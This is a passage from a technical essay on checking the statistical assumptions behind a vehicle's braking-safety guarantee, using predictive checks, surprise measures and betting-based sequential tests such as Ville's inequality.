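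The assumption that the network eventually detects every obstacle isn't monitorable. No finite record can refute it, because the network might still detect a missed obstacle later, and none can confirm it, because another obstacle may always appear. Adding a deadline of 0.2 seconds makes the assumption monitorable, since a single late detection refutes it. The deadline also makes the assumption more useful for the proof, because detecting an obstacle after the collision doesn't help.

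This definition of monitorability is too broad for a safety alarm. "The vehicle will cross a dry road at some point" is monitorable because crossing one dry road confirms it, but no record could refute it. The definition also assumes that the record is complete, but an obstacle that no sensor detects doesn't appear in it. Even the deadline can therefore be checked only if some other instrument reports the obstacle.

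For an alarm, it is more helpful to sort assumptions by what it would take to refute them:

| What a finite record can do | Assumption behind the proof | Assumption behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refute it in one step | The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² when fully applied | No camera frame arrives that every theory rules out |
| Refute it only statistically | The average error of the distance sensor is zero | A wet road looks dry as often as the theory implies |
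| Refute it only through the harm | The network misses no obstacle, and there is no second sensor | On a dry road, the plan fails once in a thousand times |
| Never refute it | The network eventually detects every obstacle | A probability of 0.8 is the right degree of belief that this road is dry |

Even a one-step refutation depends on the instrument being accurate. A reading of 4 m/s² could mean weak brakes or a faulty accelerometer. Which one is at fault matters for the repair, but it makes little difference to the alarm if the guarantee needs both to work.

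Refuting a statistical assumption takes time and usually requires a reference measurement. Suppose the distance sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and it also reads 0.5 metres too far on average. A single reading would not reveal the bias, so the vehicle would keep using the biased sensor while it collected more. The average of 25 independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, so the bias would then stand out, but only if a second instrument provided the true distances.

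An assumption's place in this table depends on the available instruments and tests. On clear ice, the assumption about grip may be refuted only when the vehicle fails to stop. With a light braking test a few hundred metres before the obstacle, a single reading can refute it, at least for that stretch of road. One practical use of the table is to find assumptions that only harm can refute. For these, the designers should look for another sensor, an earlier test or a different assumption.

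### Exchangeability and the prior

The Bayesian estimate has assumptions that are harder to classify. When the engineer treated a second dry-looking frame as further evidence, she assumed that frames are independent once the state of the road is fixed. This implies *exchangeability*, meaning the probability of a sequence of frames doesn't depend on their order.

Data can contradict exchangeability, because it implies that every order of the same frames is equally probable. Five dry-looking frames and five wet-looking ones can appear in 252 different orders of dry and wet. Only two of these separate the kinds completely, so the chance of seeing all five dry frames before all five wet ones, or the reverse, is about 0.8%. Seeing the dry frames first and the wet ones after therefore suggests that the road changed. But this evidence appears only after the change, so the recorded frames can't reveal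 a change that begins with the next frame.

Some failures of independence don't affect the order of the frames. On clear ice, every frame may look dry for the same reason. Ten identical frames look the same in any order, so they give no evidence against exchangeability, although they contain little more information than one frame. To detect this dependence, the engineer would have to compare frames from many roads whose condition she later learned.

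The prior of 0.8 for a dry road can mean two things. It may be a claim about how often roads are dry, which we can test by counting dry roads. If the claim is right, we would expect about 80 of 100 independently chosen roads to be dry, with a standard deviation of 4, so a count of 60 would be strong evidence against it. The prior may instead be a degree of belief about this particular road, in which case finding the road dry or wet would not contradict it.

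Scientist AI's prior favoring short theories is harder to test than the prior for roads. There is only one world, so nobody can count how often short theories turn out to be true. Observations can contradict only the forecast that this prior and the theories produce together.

### The assumptions that failed in verified software

Software provides some evidence about which assumptions fail in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that run across several computers. Their developers had proved important parts correct, but code review and testing still revealed 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

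None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. It seems that the proofs kept bugs out of the protocols and that the 16 bugs arose where the proofs' assumptions were false.

Most of the bugs were at the boundary between the verified part and everything else, although three research prototypes are a small sample and a count of bugs depends on where people look. Assumptions about sensing and perception describe a similar boundary, and in the survey by Li and colleagues, these were the ones researchers often left vague. Engineers with limited time should probably start their list with assumptions about these boundaries.

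*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a written contract for each such boundary. For a learned component, the contract would state the sensor quality, delays, operating conditions and data distribution under which its output should be reliable. If one of these conditions fails, the component should report "unknown" or a degraded status instead of its usual answer. In the braking vehicle, an "unknown" distance would let the controller brake early instead of relying on a confident but wrong reading. The paper also suggests using large AI models to look for missing assumptions, as long as something else checks the results.

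## Checking a Bayesian model against its own predictions

An engineer can test the assumptions behind a Bayesian estimate jointly, by comparing the model's forecast with data.

Suppose she has logged the braking rate in 200 emergency stops, and models the rates as independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation. A posterior predictive check of this model has five steps:

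1. Fit the model to the log, which gives a posterior for the mean and standard deviation.
2. Draw one mean and one standard deviation from the posterior.
3. Use them to simulate a replicated dataset of 200 stops.
4. Compute a *diagnostic*, a number that summarises the dataset. Here it is the lowest braking rate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 perhaps 1,000 times, and see where the lowest rate in the real log falls among the simulated ones.

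If the fitted mean is about 6 m/s² and the standard deviation about 0.4, the lowest braking rate in a simulated log will usually be between 4.5 and 5.2. If the real log contains a stop at 3.5, almost certainly none of the 1,000 simulated logs has a stop near that rate. The model therefore gives practically no probability to braking this weak, even though it has already happened.

Let y_obs be the observed data, θ the parameters, y_rep a replicated dataset and d the diagnostic. The replicated data come from the posterior predictive distribution

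p(y_rep | y_obs) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y_obs) dθ,

and the posterior predictive p-value is

p = P( d(y_rep) ≥ d(y_obs) | y_obs ).

In practice, p is the share of simulated datasets whose diagnostic is at least as large as the real one. A value near 1 is as suspicious as a value near 0. In the braking example, p is 1 because every simulated minimum is above 3.5. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) uses the two-sided value 2 min(p, 1 − p), which is small when p is near either 0 or 1.

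### Prior and posterior versions

In 1980 George Box proposed the *prior predictive check*, in which the analyst draws the parameters from the prior instead of the posterior. The simulated data then show what the model predicts before it is fitted to any data. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) traces the posterior version to Irwin Guttman in 1967 and Donald Rubin in 1984. In 1996 Gelman, Meng and Stern extended the posterior check to diagnostics that depend on the parameters as well as the data, such as the average squared residual divided by the variance predicted by the model. For each posterior draw, the analyst computes this number for the real and the simulated data with the same parameters. The analyst then counts how often, across draws, the simulated value is larger.

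Prior predictive simulation is useful before any fitting. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (Gabry, Simpson and colleagues, 2017) models air pollution around the world from satellite estimates and 2,980 ground monitors. With vague priors of a kind that textbooks sometimes recommend, the model generated physically impossible pollution levels. Tighter priors still occasionally produced more than 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre, which is far too high, but they no longer put most of their probability on absurd values. The paper recommends that the simulated data include extreme but plausible datasets and exclude completely implausible ones. For a safety estimate, including the extreme datasets matters most. If no simulated road is ever icy, the engineer has found a gap in the model without collecting any data.

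A prior predictive check can also detect a conflict between the prior and the data, but it is weak when the prior is broad. If the prior for a mean is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10, observed means of 3 and 15 would both pass. The posterior covers a narrower range of parameter values, so its predictions are much more specific.

### Ruling out a faulty computation

Real and simulated data may differ because the model is wrong, or because the software computed the posterior incorrectly. *Simulation-based calibration* tests the software separately. The analyst draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates a dataset with it, and runs the software on that dataset to get, say, 99 posterior draws. She then counts how many of the 99 are below the value she started with. If the software works, the starting value and the posterior draws have the same distribution given the simulated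 data, so over many repetitions every count from 0 to 99 should be equally common. If the computed posterior is too narrow, the starting value will fall outside the range of the draws too often, producing too many counts of 0 and 99.

Passing this test is not evidence that the model matches the world, because the model generated all the test's datasets. A model that assumes normally distributed braking rates can pass even if real braking rates are distributed differently.

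The test can also miss faults in the software. A program that ignored the data and returned the prior would pass, since the starting value and the draws would all come from the prior. Analysts therefore also check how the sampler behaves on the real data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a common method for drawing from a posterior, follows simulated trajectories that should conserve a quantity called energy. Gabry and colleagues explain that a cluster of trajectories that don't conserve energy indicates a region of the parameters that the sampler can't explore properly. Neural networks that output a posterior directly, like Scientist AI's inference machine, need further checks for unfamiliar inputs.

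### Double use of the data

A posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. Moran and colleagues use a simple example to show how badly this can fail. In their model, the observations are normal (Gaussian) with unknown mean μ and known variance σ². The data actually come from a Cauchy distribution, which also has a single peak but has tails so heavy that its mean doesn't exist. The average of 100 Cauchy draws varies as much as a single draw does. The diagnostic is the sample mean ȳ.

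With a normal prior for μ that has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², the p-value has an exact formula:

p = 1 − Φ( (ȳ − m) / √((1 + ρ)σ²/n) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ρ = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²/n), and m = ρȳ + (1 − ρ)μ₀ is the posterior mean. Take n = 100, σ² = 1, a prior with mean 0 and variance 100, and a sample mean of 3. Then ρ is 0.9999 and m is 2.9997. The numerator is 0.0003, the denominator is 0.141, and p ≈ 0.499.

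The formula depends on the data only through their mean. Fifty observations of −997 and fifty of 1,003 also have a mean of 3, so they would also give 0.499. The check shows only that the posterior mean is close to the sample mean, which would be true of almost any data because the prior is broad.

Suppose the engineer collects 100 new observations, and their mean is 4. The fitted model predicts a mean of 2.9997 with a standard deviation of 0.141, so the new mean is about 7 standard deviations above the prediction. Under the model, a mean that high has a probability of less than one in a trillion. But with Cauchy data, the means of two sets of 100 observations differ by 1 or more about 70% of the time.

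The sample mean was a poor diagnostic for the original check. A posterior predictive check on the largest value would almost certainly have shown that the model was wrong. On average, 12 or 13 of 100 Cauchy draws lie more than 5 units from the centre, while the chance that even one of 100 draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 does so is about 1 in 17,000. Gabry and colleagues therefore recommend diagnostics that are unrelated to the model's parameters, such as skewness for a normal model. Moran and colleagues agree that this works, but point out that in complicated models it is often hard to tell how closely a diagnostic is related to the parameters.

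### Why recalibration does not restore power

A p-value is *uniform* if, when the model is right, it falls below 0.05 in 5% of datasets, below 0.2 in 20%, and so on. Many papers call such a p-value "calibrated". In the Gaussian example, the p-value is close to 0.5 for nearly every dataset, so it is far from uniform.

Statisticians have proposed ways to correct p-values that aren't uniform. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura simulate many datasets from the posterior predictive distribution, compute a p-value for each, and find where the original p-value ranks among them. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk do the same with datasets simulated from the prior. Both methods can make the p-value uniform, but they only spread its values out and add no information. For example, if a p-value has the same distribution for Gaussian and Cauchy data, so does its rank.

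In the example above, sample means simulated from the prior have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 10, so an observed mean of 3 gives a recalibrated value of about 0.62. This seems better than a value that is always near 0.5, but it still depends only on the mean, so the fifty observations of −997 and fifty of 1,003 would again give the same result. The correction also takes a lot of computation, since every simulated dataset needs its own fit.

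The *partial predictive check*, which Bayarri and Berger proposed in 2000, removes the overlap by fitting the model only to the information in the data that the diagnostic does not already contain. This gives uniform p-values for large samples, but it can be difficult to compute, and the analyst has to repeat it for each new diagnostic. It also reaches a limit in the Gaussian example, where the sample mean contains all the information in the data about μ. Removing the sample mean leaves nothing to fit, so the check becomes the prior predictive check.

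### Holding data back

In a *holdout predictive check*, the analyst fits the model to one part of the data, y_obs, and compares the simulations with another part, y_new:

p = P( d(y_rep) ≥ d(y_new) | y_obs, y_new ).

Moran and colleagues prove that this p-value is uniform in the limit of large samples if the model is right and the diagnostic is approximately normal. Li and Huggins found that an earlier version of the method didn't have this property. The corrected version is the same as their *single split check*, which the two groups developed independently.

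A check's *power* is the probability that it rejects a wrong model. In the Gaussian example, a two-sided holdout check at the 5% level has a power of about 91% against Cauchy data with 100 observations in each part, and about 99% with 10,000. The posterior predictive check with the same diagnostic has almost no power at either size.

Overfitting produces a similar contrast. Moran and colleagues ran a ridge regression, a linear regression whose prior pulls the coefficients towards zero, with n = 50 observations and p = 100 coefficients. Five of the true coefficients were 3.5, and the other 95 came from a standard normal distribution. A larger prior variance c weakened the pull towards zero. With twice as many coefficients as observations and a large c, the model could fit the 50 points closely and still get the coefficients badly wrong, and the holdout p-values clustered near 0. The posterior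 predictive p-values stayed near 0.5 for every c, and neither method of recalibration led to a rejection. Box's prior check rejected the model, but only at larger values of c than the holdout check needed.

They found the same pattern in a topic model of 100,000 *New York Times* articles. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a set of probabilities for words. They split each of 1,000 further documents in half, inferred its mixture from one half and checked the model against the other. As they raised the number of topics to 1,000, the posterior predictive p-value stayed near 0.5, but the holdout check began to reject the model beyond about 200 topics.

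With too few topics, the holdout check did not reject the model either. A model that is too simple can compensate by widening its forecast, which makes real data look unremarkable. Li and Huggins derive the same effect for a Gaussian model with a fixed standard deviation and the mean as diagnostic. If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, the check rejects the model only about a third of the time, however much data there is. If it is half the assumed one, the check rejects the model about once in 11,000 times. A forecast that is too wide may be the safer error for braking rates, but it is not always safer, because a forecast that treats every outcome as possible gives a planner no basis for preferring a safe plan to a dangerous one.

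### Many small splits

Li and Huggins proposed the *divided split check* to address this limited power. The analyst divides the data into k groups, performs a single split check in each, and tests whether the k p-values look uniform. The p-values cluster near 0 and 1 if the forecast is too narrow, and in the middle if it is too wide. Either pattern indicates a misspecified model. The power approaches 1 as the data grow, provided that the misspecification affects the distribution of the p-values. For well-behaved models, Li and Huggins suggest setting k to about n^0.49, where n is the number of observations. With 5,000 observations, that means roughly 65 groups of 77.

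One test of these checks used 327,346 flights that left New York in 2013 and a simple one-parameter model of how long delays last. The diagnostic was the reciprocal of the average delay, which is essentially what the model estimates. In samples of 500 to 5,000 flights, the posterior predictive check never rejected the model. The single split check rejected it about half the time at every sample size, and the divided check soon reached a power of 1.

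A small dataset reverses the ranking. In 1882 Simon Newcomb made 66 measurements of the time light takes to travel about 7.4 kilometres, and a few were much too low. Li and Huggins fitted a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, and obtained these two-sided p-values:

| Diagnostic | Posterior predictive | Single split | Divided split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.592 |
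| Mean | 0.996 | 0.608 | 0.533 |
| 95th percentile | 0.010 | 0.762 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.944 | 0.000 | 0.239 |

The posterior predictive check detects the problem in both tails but not in the mean or standard deviation, which the model fits. The divided check detects no problem because each group has only eight or nine measurements. The single split check rejects the model most strongly on the standard deviation, but with so few odd measurements, this result may depend on which half they landed in.

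Posterior predictive checks can even be more powerful than split checks. In one of Li and Huggins's simulations, the data came in groups and varied more within each group than the model assumed. A posterior predictive check that used the upper quartile of each group had more power than every split check because it did not have to set aside any data.

### What to hold out

The held-out data determine what the check tests. If an engineer has many stops from each of 50 roads, she can hold back some stops from every road to test whether the model describes roads it was fitted to. Or she can hold back all the stops from some roads to test its forecast for a new road, which is usually the forecast required for a safety estimate.

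The choice of held-out data also matters when observations are ordered in time. Li and Huggins fitted a better model of the flight delays that allowed for month, weekday and distance. The p-value was 0.132 in an ordinary posterior predictive check and 0.626 when they held out observations from throughout the year. When they fitted the model to the first half of the record and held out the second, the p-value was 0.000 to three decimal places. The model could fill gaps in its data but couldn't predict the months ahead, and an engineer who shuffled the log before splitting it would have missed this failure.

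Even a check that splits the data by road or by date misses some failures. If the log contains no stops on clear ice, neither half contains evidence about ice. The theory of holdout checks assumes that the new data come from the same population as the old.

### Leaving out one observation at a time

Holding out half the data weakens both the fit and the test. A *leave-one-out check* avoids most of this loss by predicting each observation from all the others. For observation i, the analyst computes

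uᵢ = P( ỹᵢ ≤ yᵢ | all observations except yᵢ ),

where ỹᵢ is the model's forecast. If the model is right, the values u₁ to uₙ should be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1.

LOO-PIT values are not independent, because each observation helps to form the forecasts for all the others. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) shows that this dependence weakens as the data grow but strengthens as the model becomes more complex. The dependence makes the values more evenly spread than independent values would be, so a standard test of uniformity, which assumes independence, rejects wrong models too rarely.

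Tesso and Vehtari instead calculate a separate p-value for each point, transform it to tan(π(0.5 − p)) and average the results. If all the p-values are uniform, each transformed value has a Cauchy distribution. Because this distribution has heavy tails, a few extreme values dominate the average, and correlations among the rest hardly affect its tail. For example, if one of 100 p-values is 0.0001 and the others are all 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.01. In their experiments, these tests had much more power than tests that assume independence.

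Leave-one-out checks test predictions for one observation at a time, so they can't test how observations vary together, as Gabry and colleagues note. Near-duplicates in the data can also easily make the results misleading. If the log contains ten almost identical camera frames from one road and the analyst leaves one out, the model still has the other nine and will predict the missing frame very well.

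### Checking generative models

Many modern simulators, including some learned world models, generate data from hidden variables. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network compresses each observation into a few hidden variables, and a decoder network turns hidden variables back into an observation. Training assumes that the hidden variables follow a simple prior, usually a normal distribution. The encoded data often have a different distribution, so values drawn from the prior decode into unrealistic output. Developers therefore often sample from the distribution of the encoded data instead, called the *aggregated posterior*.

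Dutta and Moran (2026) adapt the holdout check to this practice in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*. They divide the data into three parts, train the model on the first, and encode the second to obtain the hidden numbers. Then they decode samples of those numbers and compare the output with the third part.

The first test of this check used a simple linear model whose prior was wrong because the true hidden variables formed two clusters. Data simulated from the prior almost always failed the check, while data simulated from the aggregated posterior gave nearly uniform p-values. So a model with a false component passed, which is the correct result because the check tests the simulator's output, not whether each component is true.

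The results for variational autoencoders were more mixed. On simulated data with heavy tails, the p-values clustered at 0 and 1. Dutta and Moran can't say whether the cause was the sampling method or excessive training and approximation errors. On daily returns of two American stock indices, the simplest version of the method gave p-values consistent with uniformity. But Dutta and Moran formed their three datasets by resampling one record with replacement, so the same day may appear in both the training and the held-out data, which makes this result weaker evidence than the simulations. They also acknowledge that the conditions for uniform p-values must be verified separately for each kind of model.

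The remedies differ in what they demand:

| Check | Cost in data | Cost in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Partial predictive | None held out | A new and often difficult calculation for each diagnostic |
| Holdout or single split | Often half; excludes diagnostics that need all observations at once | One more fit, at about half the cost of the original |
| Divided split | A large dataset; unreliable if the prior carries even 1% as much weight as the data | Many small fits, together about as costly as the original |
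| Leave-one-out | One observation at a time | n fits, or a shortcut that reweights the draws from one fit and warns when it is unreliable |
| Aggregated | Three separate parts, with the held-out part much smaller than the others | Training, encoding and simulation |

### Choosing diagnostics for safety

A predictive check can't find a fault that doesn't affect its diagnostic. A general-purpose diagnostic such as the average log-likelihood mostly reflects ordinary cases, and a model can predict those well while being wrong about the rare ones that cause harm. The engineer should first identify the harm, then choose a diagnostic that measures the features of the data that would make that harm more likely.

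For a vehicle, the tails to check include the lowest braking rate, the longest delay before the brakes act and the largest error in measured distance. Collisions are usually too rare for their count to be a useful check. If the true rate is one in 1,000 stops and the model predicts one in 100,000, a log of 100 stops will contain no collisions about 90% of the time, which is consistent with both rates. The smallest distance left between vehicle and obstacle is more informative, because every stop provides a measurement. But Moran and colleagues point out that the maxima of quite different distributions can converge to the same limiting distribution, in which case the largest value can't distinguish them, so it makes sense to check a tail percentile as well.

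**Dependence.** Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles, and the model treats their misses as independent. In 10,000 encounters, it predicts about 100 misses by each sensor and one by both. If the log contains 100 misses by each but 30 by both, every check on a single sensor will pass, although the model underestimates joint misses, the dangerous case, by a factor of 30. The diagnostic therefore has to count joint misses. For the stock indices, Dutta and Moran similarly used the share of days on which both moved sharply in the same direction. For data in time order, Li and Huggins used the correlation between each day's value and later ones. Even an elaborate model of daily births in the United States failed this check when they used the earlier years to predict the later ones.

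**Subgroups.** A detector might find 99% of obstacles by day but only 59% at night. If a tenth of the obstacles appear at night, it finds 95% overall. A model that assumes a single detection rate of 95% correctly predicts 50 misses in 1,000 encounters, but it predicts only 5 misses in the 100 encounters at night, where 41 occur. Gabry and colleagues checked their pollution models region by region for this reason, and found that models that allowed for regional differences fitted better. The groups that matter here are those where an error would do the most damage, such as children near the road, even if they make up little of the data.

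Running many diagnostics makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent diagnostics and a threshold of 5% for each, a correct model fails at least one check 64% of the time. The engineer can lower each threshold to 0.25%, which keeps the overall rate of false alarms below 5% but makes real faults harder to detect. She loses less statistical power if she uses a short list of diagnostics, fixed before she sees the held-out data.

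### Whether the p-values need to be uniform

Andrew Gelman, who helped to develop posterior predictive checks, does not accept that their p-values have to be uniform. He thinks a p-value near 0.5 for the sample mean correctly indicates that the fitted model would produce data with a mean like the one observed. This doesn't show that the model is true, but Gelman doesn't expect any model to be exactly true, so he has little interest in how often a check would reject a true one. He wants to find out which features of the data the model fails to reproduce, and by how much, so that he can improve it. Gabry and colleagues, including Gelman, accordingly call posterior predictive checking "mostly qualitative" and rely heavily on plots.

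Those who want error rates reply that nobody can interpret a p-value without knowing how it behaves when the model is right. Moran and colleagues note that a p-value of 0.4 is unremarkable if a correct model gives uniform p-values, but surprising if it nearly always gives 0.5. Li and Huggins extend the objection to plots, since an analyst who compares real data with simulations by eye also needs to know how closely they should match when the model is right.

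Gelman's position is convincing for building models. An analyst who compares plots and chooses diagnostics with care can learn a great deal without a rejection threshold. This approach also avoids a weakness of formal tests, which reject models for harmless errors when given enough data. If a detector misses 1.01% of obstacles and the model predicts 1%, ten million encounters are enough to put the observed rate more than three standard deviations from the prediction, though the difference has no practical effect on safety. Li and Huggins themselves suggest that the single split check's tendency to overlook small deviations may be an advantage.

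An automatic alarm has no analyst to look at the plot, so someone has to set the threshold in advance and justify it to the people affected by false alarms and missed ones. Posterior predictive p-values tend to stay away from 0 and 1, so an alarm from one deserves attention, but the absence of an alarm is very weak evidence that the model is right. With the mean as the diagnostic, the p-value would almost never cross a threshold of 0.01, whether the model was right or wrong. For a holdout check with a uniform p-value, the same threshold produces a false alarm in about one of every 100 checks of a correct model. That rate applies to each check, so a vehicle that repeats the check every day will eventually raise a false alarm even if its model is correct.

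## Testing predictions continuously as observations arrive

A model that passes a predictive check before deployment can become wrong later. Brake pads wear, sensors drift, and winter brings road conditions that are missing from a summer log. The engineer therefore has to keep comparing forecasts with observations while the vehicle operates. If she repeats the holdout check every day on fresh data with a threshold of 0.01, the check has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm within 100 days and a 97% chance within a year, even if the model is correct.

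Repeated testing raises too many false alarms even when each test uses all the data so far. Suppose an analyst repeats an ordinary 5% test of the mean on all her measurements each time a new batch arrives. If the model is right and the measurements are normally distributed, she will reject it at some point in about 19% of cases with 10 equal batches, 37% with 100, and more than half with 1,000. With unlimited checks, she is certain to reject a correct model eventually, because the p-value fluctuates as data arrive and she stops at the first low value. Dividing the threshold by the number of checks would control the error rate, but she would have to fix that number in advance.

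### Surprisal and the indices of Weaver and Good

A continuous test needs a measure of how badly the model predicted each observation. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 measures of surprise from research on the brain and behaviour. Some are much better than others at revealing that a model is wrong.

The simplest measure is *surprisal*, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model assigned to the observation y. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. High surprisal does not always indicate a problem with the model. If a sensor can return 1,000 different readings and the model assigns them equal probability, every reading has a surprisal of about 10 bits.

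In 1948 Warren Weaver proposed an index that takes the other possible outcomes into account. For outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the index of outcome i is

(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) / pᵢ.

The numerator is the average probability of an outcome under the model. For the 1,000 equally probable readings, the index is always 1. For a warning light that comes on with probability 0.001, the index is about 998 when the light comes on, although the surprisal is about 10 bits in both cases. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) explains that an event must be rare to be surprising, but that rarity alone is not enough.

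For a Poisson count with a large mean λ, the numerator is about 1/(2√(πλ)), a result by Redheffer that *A surprising result about surprise index* (2024) discusses. If the model predicts an average of 100 false detections a day, a day with 130 has an index of about 49, while a day with 100 has an index of 0.7.

I. J. Good's logarithmic version is the surprisal of the observation minus the average surprisal under the model. It is zero for each of the equally probable readings and almost 10 bits for the warning light. An engineer can add these values up over many observations, but a low total does not mean that the model is right. If the model assumes a detection rate of 0.6, the average surprisal under the model is 0.97 bits. If the sensor in fact detects every obstacle, the surprisal is only 0.74 bits each time, so the total falls by about 0.23 bits with each observation even though the model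 is wrong.

### Observations that leave beliefs unchanged

*Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (Itti and Baldi, 2009) defines *Bayesian surprise* as how far an observation moves the observer's beliefs, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(posterior‖prior). The unit is the "wow". For a single hypothesis, *Novelty or Surprise?* defines one wow as a twofold change in the hypothesis's probability.

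This definition was meant to capture subjective surprise, and it handles a puzzle that *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls the snow-screen paradox. Each frame of television static is extremely improbable, so its surprisal is enormous. But a viewer who has recognised the static learns nothing from the next frame, so her Bayesian surprise falls towards zero.

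The same property makes Bayesian surprise a poor way to detect a wrong model. In the earlier model, the road is dry with prior probability 0.8 and wet with prior probability 0.2. Suppose the vehicle measures a braking rate of 1 m/s², which has a probability of 1 in a million on a dry road and 1.2 in a million on a wet one. The probability of "dry" falls only from 0.80 to 0.77, so Bayesian surprise is small, because both theories predicted the observation about equally badly.

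*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* gives an identity that separates the two effects:

−log p(y) = D(posterior‖prior) + U,

where U is the average surprisal of y under the individual hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. Bayesian surprise leaves out U, which contains almost all the evidence of misfit here. The table compares this observation with an ordinary camera frame that looks wet, which has probability 0.05 on a dry road and 0.5 on a wet one.

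| Observation | Surprisal (bits) | Bayesian surprise | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking at 1 m/s² | 19.9 | 0.004 | 19.9 |
| Wet-looking frame | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

An alarm based on Bayesian surprise would go off at the wet-looking frame, which the model handles well, but not at the braking rate, which neither theory explains.

Modirshanechi and colleagues also describe the *Bayes-factor surprise*, a measure for detecting sudden changes. It divides the probability of an observation under the original prior by its probability under current beliefs. If the model puts the chance of a change at 1 in 1,000 per step, an observation 1,000 times as probable under the prior as under current beliefs makes the learner give about equal weight to keeping those beliefs and restarting from the prior. The measure works if the new conditions were among the original hypotheses. If the vehicle already assigns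 99% probability to a dry road when it brakes at 1 m/s², the ratio is only about 1.04, so this measure also misses the misfit.

### Betting against the model

Surprisal reflects the misfit, but the engineer still needs a rule for combining many observations that limits false alarms no matter how often she checks. She can base this rule on an imaginary bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 and uses her own forecast q to bet against the model's forecast p. Each observation x multiplies the bettor's wealth by the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x).

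If the model is right, the expected multiplier is

Σₓ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σₓ q(x) = 1,

so the game is fair and she can't expect to profit. Mathematicians call her wealth a *test martingale*: it is never negative, it starts at 1, and under the model its expected next value is its current value. She may change q before every observation, as long as she uses only past data.

*Ville's inequality*, which *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) traces to Jean Ville's 1939 doctoral thesis, states that if the model is right, the probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 1/a is at most a. To see why, suppose she stops betting as soon as she reaches 1/a. Choosing when to stop can't make a fair game favourable, so her expected wealth is still at most 1. If she reached 1/a with a probability greater than a, her expected wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible. An alarm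 set at a wealth of 1,000 therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever going off under a correct model, even if the vehicle runs for years.

### How long detection takes

Suppose the model gives a sensor a detection rate of 0.6, the true rate is 0.4, and the bettor knows this. Each miss multiplies her wealth by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each detection multiplies it by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The logarithm of her wealth therefore grows on average by

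D = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.081

per observation. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true rate to the model's rate, and *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) credits its reading as a growth rate of wealth to J. L. Kelly in 1956. After n observations the log wealth is about nD, so it reaches ln(1/a) at roughly

n ≈ ln(1/a) / D.

With a = 0.001, this is 6.91/0.081, or about 85 observations. Dividing a by ten sets a stricter limit on false alarms and adds only 28 observations. A smaller error in the model takes more observations to detect. If a sensor misses 2% of obstacles when the model predicts 1%, D falls to about 0.004 and detection takes about 1,765 observations.

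In the first example, wealth first exceeds 1,000 when misses outnumber detections by 18. This takes 90 observations on average, with a standard deviation of about 46, so a vehicle that meets one obstacle a minute would often drive for more than two hours before the alarm. If the model is right, the chance that misses ever lead by 18 is (2/3)¹⁸, or about 0.07%, slightly below the 0.1% limit.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls the inequality "quite tight" in practice, but over a short period the threshold of 1/a can be higher than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an operator who commits to a fixed monitoring period can use a lower threshold, but monitoring beyond that period may push the false alarm rate above its limit.

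### The cost of not knowing the alternative

A real bettor doesn't know the true rate. If the truth is r and she bets on q, her log wealth grows at the rate

D(r‖p) − D(r‖q),

so she loses speed in proportion to her own error. In the sensor example, betting on 0.5 instead of 0.4 raises the detection time from 85 to about 113 observations. Betting on 0.2 makes the growth rate slightly negative, so she can reach a wealth of 1,000 only by luck. In more than a third of cases she would never raise the alarm, even though the model is wrong. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021) makes a similar point about bets on the results of vaccine trials: some strategies earn much more than others, even among those that should all make money.

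She can protect herself by dividing her initial wealth among many forecasts. If she spreads it evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, the forecasts close to the true rate soon hold most of her wealth, and detection takes about 112 observations if the misses arrive at their expected rate. Dividing her wealth lowers its logarithm by roughly half the logarithm of n for each unknown parameter. Alternatively, she can estimate the rate from past observations and bet on the latest estimate.

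Neither strategy detects a fault that doesn't affect what she bets on. Suppose the sensor detects 90% of obstacles by day and 30% at night, with equally many obstacles in each period. The overall rate is 60%, as the model predicts, so no fixed bet on the overall rate will make money in the long run. A bettor who knows the two rates and uses the time of day needs only about 34 observations to detect the fault. The choice of bet therefore limits which faults she can find, just as the choice of diagnostic does in a predictive check.

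To reject a whole set of hypotheses, the bettor plays a separate game against each one and counts only her smallest wealth, as *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes. In the earlier example where Bayes' rule became almost certain of a false detection rate, a bettor who backed the true rate would have finished 1,000 trials with a wealth of at least 10³⁵ against each hypothesis.

### Changes after a long period without errors

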